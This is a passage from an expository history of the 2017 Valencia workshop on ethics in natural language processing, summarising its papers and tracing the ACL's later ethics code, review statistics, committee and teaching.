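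One reviewer called their appeal to stay out of unethical work "naïve". They replied that individuals can bring about change through their own choices, and that people in such a sought-after profession can't excuse themselves by saying they have a family to feed. They added that working for more ethical companies and buying from them would encourage other companies to improve. Hovy and Spruit had been less hopeful, at least about dual use, where they thought a single researcher could do little. Fort and Couillault's survey showed that refusals do happen, but neither side had evidence of how often a refusal stopped a project.

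As a thought experiment, Leidner and Plachouras applied their procedure to two past cases. One was the Unix spelling checker. A 1978 version by Doug McIlroy emailed him words missing from its dictionary, which he used to improve the dictionary. The purpose was harmless, but an author might not want words from a private document to go to a stranger. Leidner and Plachouras did not know whether all users were aware of the emails, and McIlroy had not replied when they asked him.

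The other case was a set of automated Twitter accounts in Mexico. They posted so much under a hashtag used by opponents of violence and corruption that real conversation became impossible, and some activists reportedly received threats. The whole application was wrong, unlike the spelling checker, which was a useful program with one questionable function.

They argued that a board would reject the Mexican bots at the planning stage and might discover the emails during a later review, particularly if outside consultants read the program's code. They admitted that a hidden function is harder to catch than a bad application. An eager programmer may forget to mention it, underestimate its importance or conceal it, and code is hard to inspect in a committee meeting. They therefore wanted board members to stay in informal contact with developers and ask questions. If a developer mentioned crowdsourcing,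 for example, a board member could suggest paying at least the legal minimum wage.

The bots are a less convincing example of the procedure's success than they seem, because people who want to silence a protest are unlikely to set up an ethics board or obey one. The procedure can help a well-meaning company that overlooks something, as in the spelling checker case, although Leidner and Plachouras thought it was more likely to miss that case.

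### Health research on social media

Adrian Benton, Glen Coppersmith and Mark Dredze based their guidelines on their experience studying mental illness through Twitter posts, and stated that they were not ethicists. More than 40,000 people a year were dying by suicide in the United States, so doing too little of this research can lead to avoidable deaths. But a study that reveals someone's illness can expose them to discrimination and discourage others from seeking treatment.

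*Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research* (Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze, 2017) is mainly for computer scientists who have never applied to an ethics review board. Under US rules, research involves human subjects if the researcher obtains data about living people by interacting with them or intervening in their lives, or obtains private information that identifies them. Benton and colleagues concluded that health researchers who collect posts or observe people's activity online are doing human-subjects research. People who label data for a study are not subjects unless the study is about how people label data.

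The three researchers' own reviewers disagreed about research that used only public posts. One thought it did not involve human subjects, while another thought it might need a full review if the data included account names. The definition of human subjects allows both opinions, since a public post is not obviously private information. Colleagues of the researchers said that university boards also varied widely.

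The rules exempt many studies of existing public data from full review, but researchers must apply to the board for the exemption. It doesn't normally cover experiments on users. For a study published in 2014, researchers altered the emotional content of people's Facebook news feeds, without obtaining informed consent, to see how their moods would change. The journal later added an expression of concern.

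Benton and colleagues recommend consent where it is possible, but no one can ask millions of Twitter users. In that case researchers can post a public statement about what they collect and why, and let people withdraw their data. Other protections depend on the risk:

- **Storage:** Researchers should restrict access and encrypt the data. They can keep sensitive labels, such as a diagnosis, in a separate file from the posts and link the two by an anonymous number. For the most sensitive data, they can use a computer with no connection to any outside network.
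- **Publication:** Talks and papers should leave out user names and pictures where the subject is sensitive. A search engine can often find the author of an exact quotation, so researchers may need to paraphrase a post or invent a similar one.
- **Sharing:** Anyone who receives the data should accept the same protections, and may need approval from their own board.
- **Linking:** Researchers should be cautious about combining accounts from different sites, even public ones. Someone may discuss an illness on a health forum under one name and use another on Twitter, and linking the two could reveal the illness to everyone who knows them there.

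Some of these measures make the data less useful. For example, if researchers replace the words of each post with codes, others can still count how often a word occurs but can't look up its meaning. The three researchers and their colleagues had used several of the protections themselves, so the advice can be followed in practice, but they had no figures on how well it prevents harm. Mieskes found that very few papers reported anonymising such data, so even the simplest items on the list would have been new to many readers, or at least missing from their papers.

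### Data protection, patient records and competitions

*Integrating the Management of Personal Data Protection and Open Science with Research Ethics* (Lewis, Moorkens and Fatema, 2017) examined the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was due to impose stricter duties on European researchers from May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. Research funders were also asking scientists to publish their data. The two demands are hard to reconcile for language data, which can identify a person even without a name. The timing of a translator's keystrokes, for instance, is distinctive enough to show who was typing. Lewis, Moorkens and Fatema recommended standard contracts for reusing data and machine-readable records of what each person had consented to, perhaps with a simple badge like those of Creative Commons licences. They based the proposal on a reading of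 the law and existing data formats, and had not built the system.

*A Short Review of Ethical Challenges in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (Šuster, Tulkens and Daelemans, 2017) points out that strict protection of patient data also causes problems. Researchers outside hospitals can rarely obtain doctors' notes, so many use the same few collections. One of the best known covers more than 58,000 admissions, all to intensive care at a single American hospital, and a program that learns from it may work badly for other patients. Asking every patient for consent can also distort a sample, because those who agree differ from those who refuse. The review suggests presuming consent unless patients opt out, and using less sensitive texts, including some 40 million veterinary records from Britain and Australia. More data would not remove errors in the notes. For example, doctors less often record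 obesity in young men, possibly because they see them as stocky. The review draws on published research for these problems, but its remedies are suggestions.

*Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks* (Parra Escartín and colleagues, 2017) deals mostly with how researchers treat one another, so it comes closest to the general academic ethics that the call had excluded. In a shared task, teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers rank them on the same data. According to the paper, winners may describe their methods vaguely, organisers may enter their own competition after seeing the test data, and teams may tune their systems to the scoring formula instead of making them useful. Richer laboratories also have more computing power. The evidence for such effects came from studies of other sciences, such as a 1991 study of secrecy among geneticists. The six researchers knew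 of no major problem in NLP with organisers who also competed, so their proposals were precautions.

"Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks" proposed that each shared task publish a checklist stating, for example, whether its organisers were taking part and whether the systems would be released afterwards. It also suggested reporting only the top half of the ranking, so that teams would not withdraw for fear of a bad result. This would conflict with another of the paper's aims, the publication of more negative results. The paper announced a survey, to start soon after the workshop, about people's experiences as organisers, annotators and competitors. The answers were meant to form the basis of the checklists.

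### Design questions and software

In *Goal-Oriented Design for Ethical Machine Learning and NLP*, Schnoebelen (2017) was more concerned with whether a project should exist. He argued that designers should consider the goals of everyone a system affects, including people who will never use it. His main example was a 2016 study by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, who claimed that a program could recognise criminals from photographs of their faces. Even if the program worked fairly well, some innocent people would face constant suspicion, and no technical improvement would settle the conflict between their goals and those of people who want more safety.

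Schnoebelen recommended a "premortem", in which a team imagines at the outset that its project has ended in disaster and explains why. He also said teams should list the people affected, ask how a mistake would harm them, and be suspicious of managers' reasons that amount to "it's legal", "it makes money" or "everyone else is doing it". The paper is an argument with examples, and the main example involves analysing images, not language. Schnoebelen also described an oil-rich country that invited bids for a system to measure public opinion of projects such as a new stadium, when its real aim was to find dissidents. He did not name the country or give a source, so readers can't check the story.

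Smiley and colleagues (2017), who included Leidner and Plachouras, had developed a system that turned economic statistics into written summaries. *Say the Right Thing Right* contains a checklist of twelve questions about harm to people, faults in the data, the wording of the text and openness about its origin. Many of the faults are small and easy to miss. For example, the World Bank's region of North America has only three members, Bermuda, Canada and the United States, and sometimes only two have figures. A program might then write that Canada has the lowest value in the region, which is true but misleading. The remedy is to check how many countries are being compared before writing the sentence. The developers answered all twelve questions for their own system and reported no serious problem. When asked how it could put a user at a disadvantage, they replied that they anticipated no disadvantages.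 Their answers show that a team can complete the checklist, but outsiders might have judged the system less favourably.

The most developed tool, RSMTool, came from educational testing. Madnani and colleagues (2017), most of them at the Educational Testing Service in Princeton, presented it in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*. It helps developers build and check systems that grade essays or spoken answers, where the scores can affect whether someone gets a university place or job. Madnani and colleagues define a test as fair if differences in scores come only from the skills it is meant to measure.

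One of its checks, differential feature functioning, examines the individual measurements from which a system calculates a grade, such as one for grammar. If native speakers of Hindi had a lower average on the grammar measurement than other candidates, this alone would not show bias, because their essays may contain more errors. The tool therefore compares essays only with others that human raters gave the same score. If the Hindi speakers' grammar values are still lower at every score level, the measurement may be picking up something that the raters did not consider a fault, and the developers should investigate.

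Madnani and colleagues demonstrated this pattern using real essays from a public competition. The essays came without information about their writers, so the researchers assigned the native languages artificially. They preferred this to using real candidates' data that they could not publish. The demonstration shows that the software works, but not that any actual test is biased. The check also relies on the human scores. If the raters marked Hindi speakers too harshly, essays with the same score would not be equally good, and the comparison could hide a bias or suggest one that does not exist.

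## What later records show about its influence

The organisers had hoped that ethics would become "a recurring theme" at NLP conferences, and it did. Within five years the ACL had an ethics code, a conference track on ethics, ethics reviewers and a permanent committee. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the workshop, because Hovy and Spruit's paper, the French group and the wider debate about machine learning also encouraged attention to ethics. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence of the workshop's influence. A document that credits the workshop, or a later work that clearly builds on one of its papers, would be stronger evidence.

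### The second workshop

The second workshop took place in New Orleans on 5 June 2018, at NAACL, the conference of the ACL's North American chapter. The ACL's *First Call for Papers, Second Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing* lists Hovy, Mitchell, Spruit and Strube as organisers, but not Bender or Wallach. In the *Second Call for Papers*, Spruit is replaced by Mark Alfano, a philosopher who had reviewed for the first workshop. The six named topics were the same as in 2017.

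The organisers of the second workshop, in 2018, received fewer submissions than in 2017 and published two papers, down from thirteen. The decline was partly their own choice, since they wanted more time for discussion. According to the ACL front matter, they invited five speakers, added an hour of round-table talks and gave over $5,000 in scholarships, which helped several students attend. They chose only three papers for talks, and the third, a study of gender and race bias in two hundred sentiment analysis systems, is missing from the proceedings, presumably because its authors used the non-archival option. The first workshop had clearly created a group of people willing to help with a second, since the 2018 programme committee included at least one author of each of the thirteen Valencia papers.

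In *Proceedings of the Second ACL Workshop on Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (Alfano, Hovy and colleagues, 2018), Allen Schmaltz suggested that papers on systems for the public should include a lay summary and a safety statement. In the same volume, Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser tested how conversational systems such as Amazon's Alexa respond to sexual harassment. Commercial systems mostly avoided answering, while systems that had learned from data sometimes gave replies that could seem flirtatious or aggressive. The researchers concluded that biased data was not the cause, because their own system replied this way even though they had trained it on "clean" data.

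The series seems to have ended after the 2018 workshop. The NLP researcher Su Lin Blodgett listed only the 2017 and 2018 workshops in a guest lecture, *Ethics in NLP* (November 2020). Workshops on narrower subjects had started by then, including one on gender bias in 2019 and one on privacy in 2020. The main conference also covered ethics by then, so a separate workshop was no longer necessary.

### The ethics track, the code and ethics review

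Blodgett dates the first ethics track to ACL 2020. A track is a subject area of the main conference with its own reviewers, so ethics papers no longer had to be reviewed under another subject. She counted more than 150 papers on ethics in NLP since the field began around 2016, most of them about bias.

The ACL adopted a code of ethics in 2020, as Tatman (2020) told an audience that July in *What I Won't Build*. It took the code from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The code asks members to avoid harm, take action against discrimination and respect privacy. Since the ACM wrote it for all of computing, the workshop can at most have influenced the ACL's decision to adopt it.

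Ethics review of submissions also began in 2020, at EMNLP, another of the field's main conferences. Benotti and Blackburn (2022), in *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, name NAACL 2021 as the first ACL conference with an ethics committee, but ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* shows that EMNLP had ethics chairs the year before. The EMNLP organisers had asked for them only after the ordinary reviewing was over. Some of the figures are:

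| Conference | Ethics chairs | Papers flagged | Papers reviewed | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | Fort, Hovy | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | Fort, Bender | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2021 | Schofield, Kan, Nissim | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| ACL 2025 | Fort, Ross | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | Ousidhoum | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The chairs supplied these figures themselves, and not all of the record is reliable. The entry for EMNLP 2021, for example, has 145 conditional acceptances from 76 reviews, and the chair of EACL 2026 was not entirely sure that there had been none. ACL 2021 is listed with zero ethics rejections, but its ethics reviewers recommended rejecting two papers, both of which were rejected on technical grounds first. Still, the table shows that ethics review seldom led to rejection. Of the 526 papers reviewed,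 87 were conditionally accepted and 20 were rejected.

The ACL's record also shows that Hovy was an ethics chair at three conferences, Bender at one, and Mieskes, who had presented the study of data handling in Valencia, at three. These appointments are the most direct connection between the workshop and the ACL's later procedures. However, these people were interested in ethics before they went to Valencia, and might have volunteered without the workshop. Fort, who was also an ethics chair three times, had been organising meetings on the subject since 2015.

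### The committee and its rules

At first, each conference ran its own ethics review. To make these reviews more consistent, the ACL established a permanent ethics committee on 6 October 2021. The ACL Ethics Committee's *2022Q1 Reports* (2022) list nine members, with Fort as one of three chairs. Hovy was a member, as was Mark Dredze, who had co-written the Valencia paper on health research.

The committee decided not to review papers itself and wrote guidelines for authors, reviewers and conference organisers. It gave authors no checklist, fearing that they might follow it blindly and miss problems that were not on it. However, authors soon had to complete one, because NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, from 2022, became part of the form for submitting papers.

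In 2017, Mieskes proposed a checklist and an extra page for describing data. ACL 2021 gave authors extra space to discuss ethics, and a checklist followed a year later. NAACL credits other sources for its checklist, mainly one from the machine learning conference NeurIPS and two from NLP. However, the ACL Ethics Committee's *ethical review recommendations* list Mieskes among the people who gave additional input in 2022. An idea from Valencia may have reached the checklist through that input, but the acknowledgement gives no details of what Mieskes contributed.

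Authors now submit papers for the main ACL conferences through a shared system, ACL Rolling Review. Under its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, a reviewer who finds a problem should describe it in terms of the ACL's code and suggest how the authors can address it. Reviewers should not rely on the laws of their own country, because the authors may live in another. This leaves out the kind of legal question that Lewis, Moorkens and Fatema had raised about European data protection.

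The ACL approved a separate policy on publication ethics on 15 June 2024 (ACL, 2024). It covers the conduct of authors and reviewers, a subject the 2017 call had mostly excluded. The ACL Ethics Committee has new chairs and has taken on other tasks, such as helping to choose the winners of a social impact award, according to its *2026Q1 Reports* (2026).

None of these rules and reports credits the workshop. Benotti and Blackburn come closest when they write that the ACL has held regular discussions of ethics "since" the 2017 workshop, but that wording only uses the workshop as a starting date and doesn't establish that it caused the discussions.

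### Later research

Prabhumoye, Boldt and colleagues (2020), who applied Kantian ethics to NLP systems in *Case Study*, wrote that Hovy and Spruit's 2016 paper "started the conversation" about social harms. They cited nine of the thirteen Valencia papers among the work that followed. Benotti and Blackburn cited five. Most of these citations are in long lists of references, so they show that researchers knew the papers and considered them relevant, but not that anyone adopted a method or changed a system because of them.

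Tatman's caption study had a more specific use as evidence for data statements. Bender and Batya Friedman, who worked on human values in technology design, proposed these structured descriptions of language datasets in 2018. A data statement gives the reason for collecting the texts, the language variety they contain, who the speakers and annotators were, and the situation in which people spoke or wrote. A buyer of a speech recogniser could then check whether its training data included speakers like their own customers. Tatman had to guess at the cause of YouTube's errors because Google did not disclose its data, and a data statement would have answered at least part of the question.

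Data statements seem to have originated outside the workshop, although they appeared a year after it and Bender, one of its organisers, helped to invent them. Bender recalled meeting Friedman before the workshop, while preparing an ethics class that she taught in the winter of 2017 and in which Friedman gave a guest lecture. The workshop therefore contributed mainly Tatman's study, which Bender cited for its example of a system that works less well for people unlike those in its training data. Bender did not expect data statements to solve bias on their own, but thought the field could not address it without them or something similar.

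A 2020 review, *Language (Technology) Is Power*, was much more critical of the new research. Blodgett, Solon Barocas, Hal Daumé III and Hanna Wallach examined 146 papers on bias in NLP. Wallach had been an organiser of the Valencia workshop and Barocas a reviewer. According to a summary by Prabhumoye and colleagues, the review found that "bias" had different meanings across the papers and that their techniques had little connection with relevant research outside NLP. Blodgett and her co-authors wanted researchers to explain why a system's behaviour is harmful and to whom, and to talk to the communities it affects.

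This criticism fits some of the Valencia papers better than others. Larson drew on gender theory and social psychology and asked researchers to state what they meant by gender, which is close to what the review later recommended for bias. Tatman measured errors and named deaf viewers and job applicants as people they could hurt, but did not ask those people about them. The criticism applies most clearly to Rudinger and colleagues, who found stereotypes in a dataset but deliberately stopped before tracing them to a harm, so they did not establish who suffers.

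In 2017 Tatman asked whether a system worked equally well for everyone. In 2020 she told her audience that reducing such differences mattered less than asking "should this be built at all". She would no longer help build surveillance technology, deceptive systems, or programs that infer a social category someone has not volunteered. As an example of the last kind, she cited her own August 2017 paper on detecting political affiliation on Twitter. Schnoebelen had asked much the same question in Valencia about whether to build a system, but Tatman's reading list names Hovy and Spruit and not him, so his influence on her is only a possibility.

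Hovy and Spruit had wanted a concerted effort on dual use, but it received less attention. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, found it largely absent from the literature. They objected that Hovy and Spruit's definition, "unintended consequences of research", leaves out deliberate misuse. The wording does leave it out, though Hovy and Spruit's own examples, such as identifying a dissident, were about deliberate misuse. Kaffee and colleagues limited the term to malicious reuse of work that its makers had not meant to be harmful, and proposed a checklist for it.

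They based both on a survey of NLP professionals in spring 2022. Of those who completed it, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Nearly a third did nothing to prevent misuse of their work. Only 48 of the 256 people who started the survey finished it, and almost all of them lived in Europe or North America. People who care about dual use were probably more likely to finish, so the figures may overstate the field's attention to it.

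### What researchers ask for and what they write

The ACL's ethics committee also surveyed members, inviting them in January 2022 to answer seven short questions (Benotti, 2022, *Call for Participation in the 2022 ACL Ethics Survey*). Asked about the committee's most urgent tasks, 50% of respondents wanted more resources and discussion to raise awareness and clarify the review policies, 36% wanted training materials for authors and reviewers, and 26% wanted more outreach. Benotti, Fort and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Ethics in NLP Authoring and Reviewing*, give these percentages without the number of respondents. The survey was voluntary, so it has the same weakness as Fort and Couillault's 2015 survey. The title of its report, *Yes, We Care (more)!*, is adapted from that of the earlier survey's report, which suggests that the committee saw its survey as a successor to the French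 group's work.

The committee took the answers as a mandate for training and offered a half-day tutorial at EACL 2023. It had planned for 100 people, but about 20 came, according to the ACL Ethics Committee's *2024Q1 Reports* (2024). The committee had hoped to hold the tutorial at the larger ACL conference, which may explain part of the difference. It did so in 2025, and *ACL 2025 Ethics Tutorial* (Benotti, Ducel and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60 people took part. They worked in groups on invented summaries of problematic studies, for example on facial recognition or the use of language models in healthcare.

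Published papers are better evidence than survey answers. Benotti and Blackburn searched the 572 long papers of ACL 2021 for sections on ethics or social impact and found them in 90 (15.7%). A year later, 141 of 604 papers (23.3%) had one. These sections were optional, but a paper on a sensitive subject could be accepted only conditionally if it lacked one. In 2021, a quarter of papers whose first author worked in the United States had such a section, compared with 9% of those from China.

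Benotti and Blackburn then read all 90 sections. They found that 74% described benefits of the research, 52% described possible harms, and 23% mentioned harms to vulnerable groups. Another 20% did none of these. Most of these were what they called disclaimers, which might say only that the work had no risks or that the crowd workers had received fair pay. They worried that such statements could become a template for students. They recorded whether a section mentioned a topic, not how well it dealt with it, so the 52% may include some very thin discussions.

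Ethics sections were longer in papers that had gone through ethics review, averaging 46 lines against 26, and mentioned harms more often (69% against 43%). Benotti and Blackburn suggest that review may help authors think more deeply. Reviewers may also have flagged the papers with more harms to discuss, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Some researchers remained unconvinced of the exercise's value. One told Benotti and Blackburn that a supervisor laughed when asked about the ethics section.

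Teaching has changed more slowly than the conference rules. In 2015, few of Fort and Couillault's respondents knew of an ethics class. Bender and Hovy tried to help other teachers with a tutorial at ACL 2020, described in *Integrating Ethics into the NLP Curriculum* (Bender, Hovy and Schofield, 2020). Nissim, Patti and Savoldi write in *Practising responsibility* (2025) that until recently students mostly heard about the subject in isolated lectures or seminars, and that there is still no main textbook.

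Their own course started at the University of Groningen in the academic year 2021/22 and was due to run for the fifth time in 2025/26. They have also taught it in Pavia and Turin. In one assignment, students choose published papers and compare their ethics statements with the ACL's checklist. In another, they label the emotions in a set of texts and see whether they agree. For its final project, the first class interviewed senior researchers, most of them members of the ACL's ethics committee. Later classes instead explained language technology and its risks to high school students, a task that became more urgent after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.
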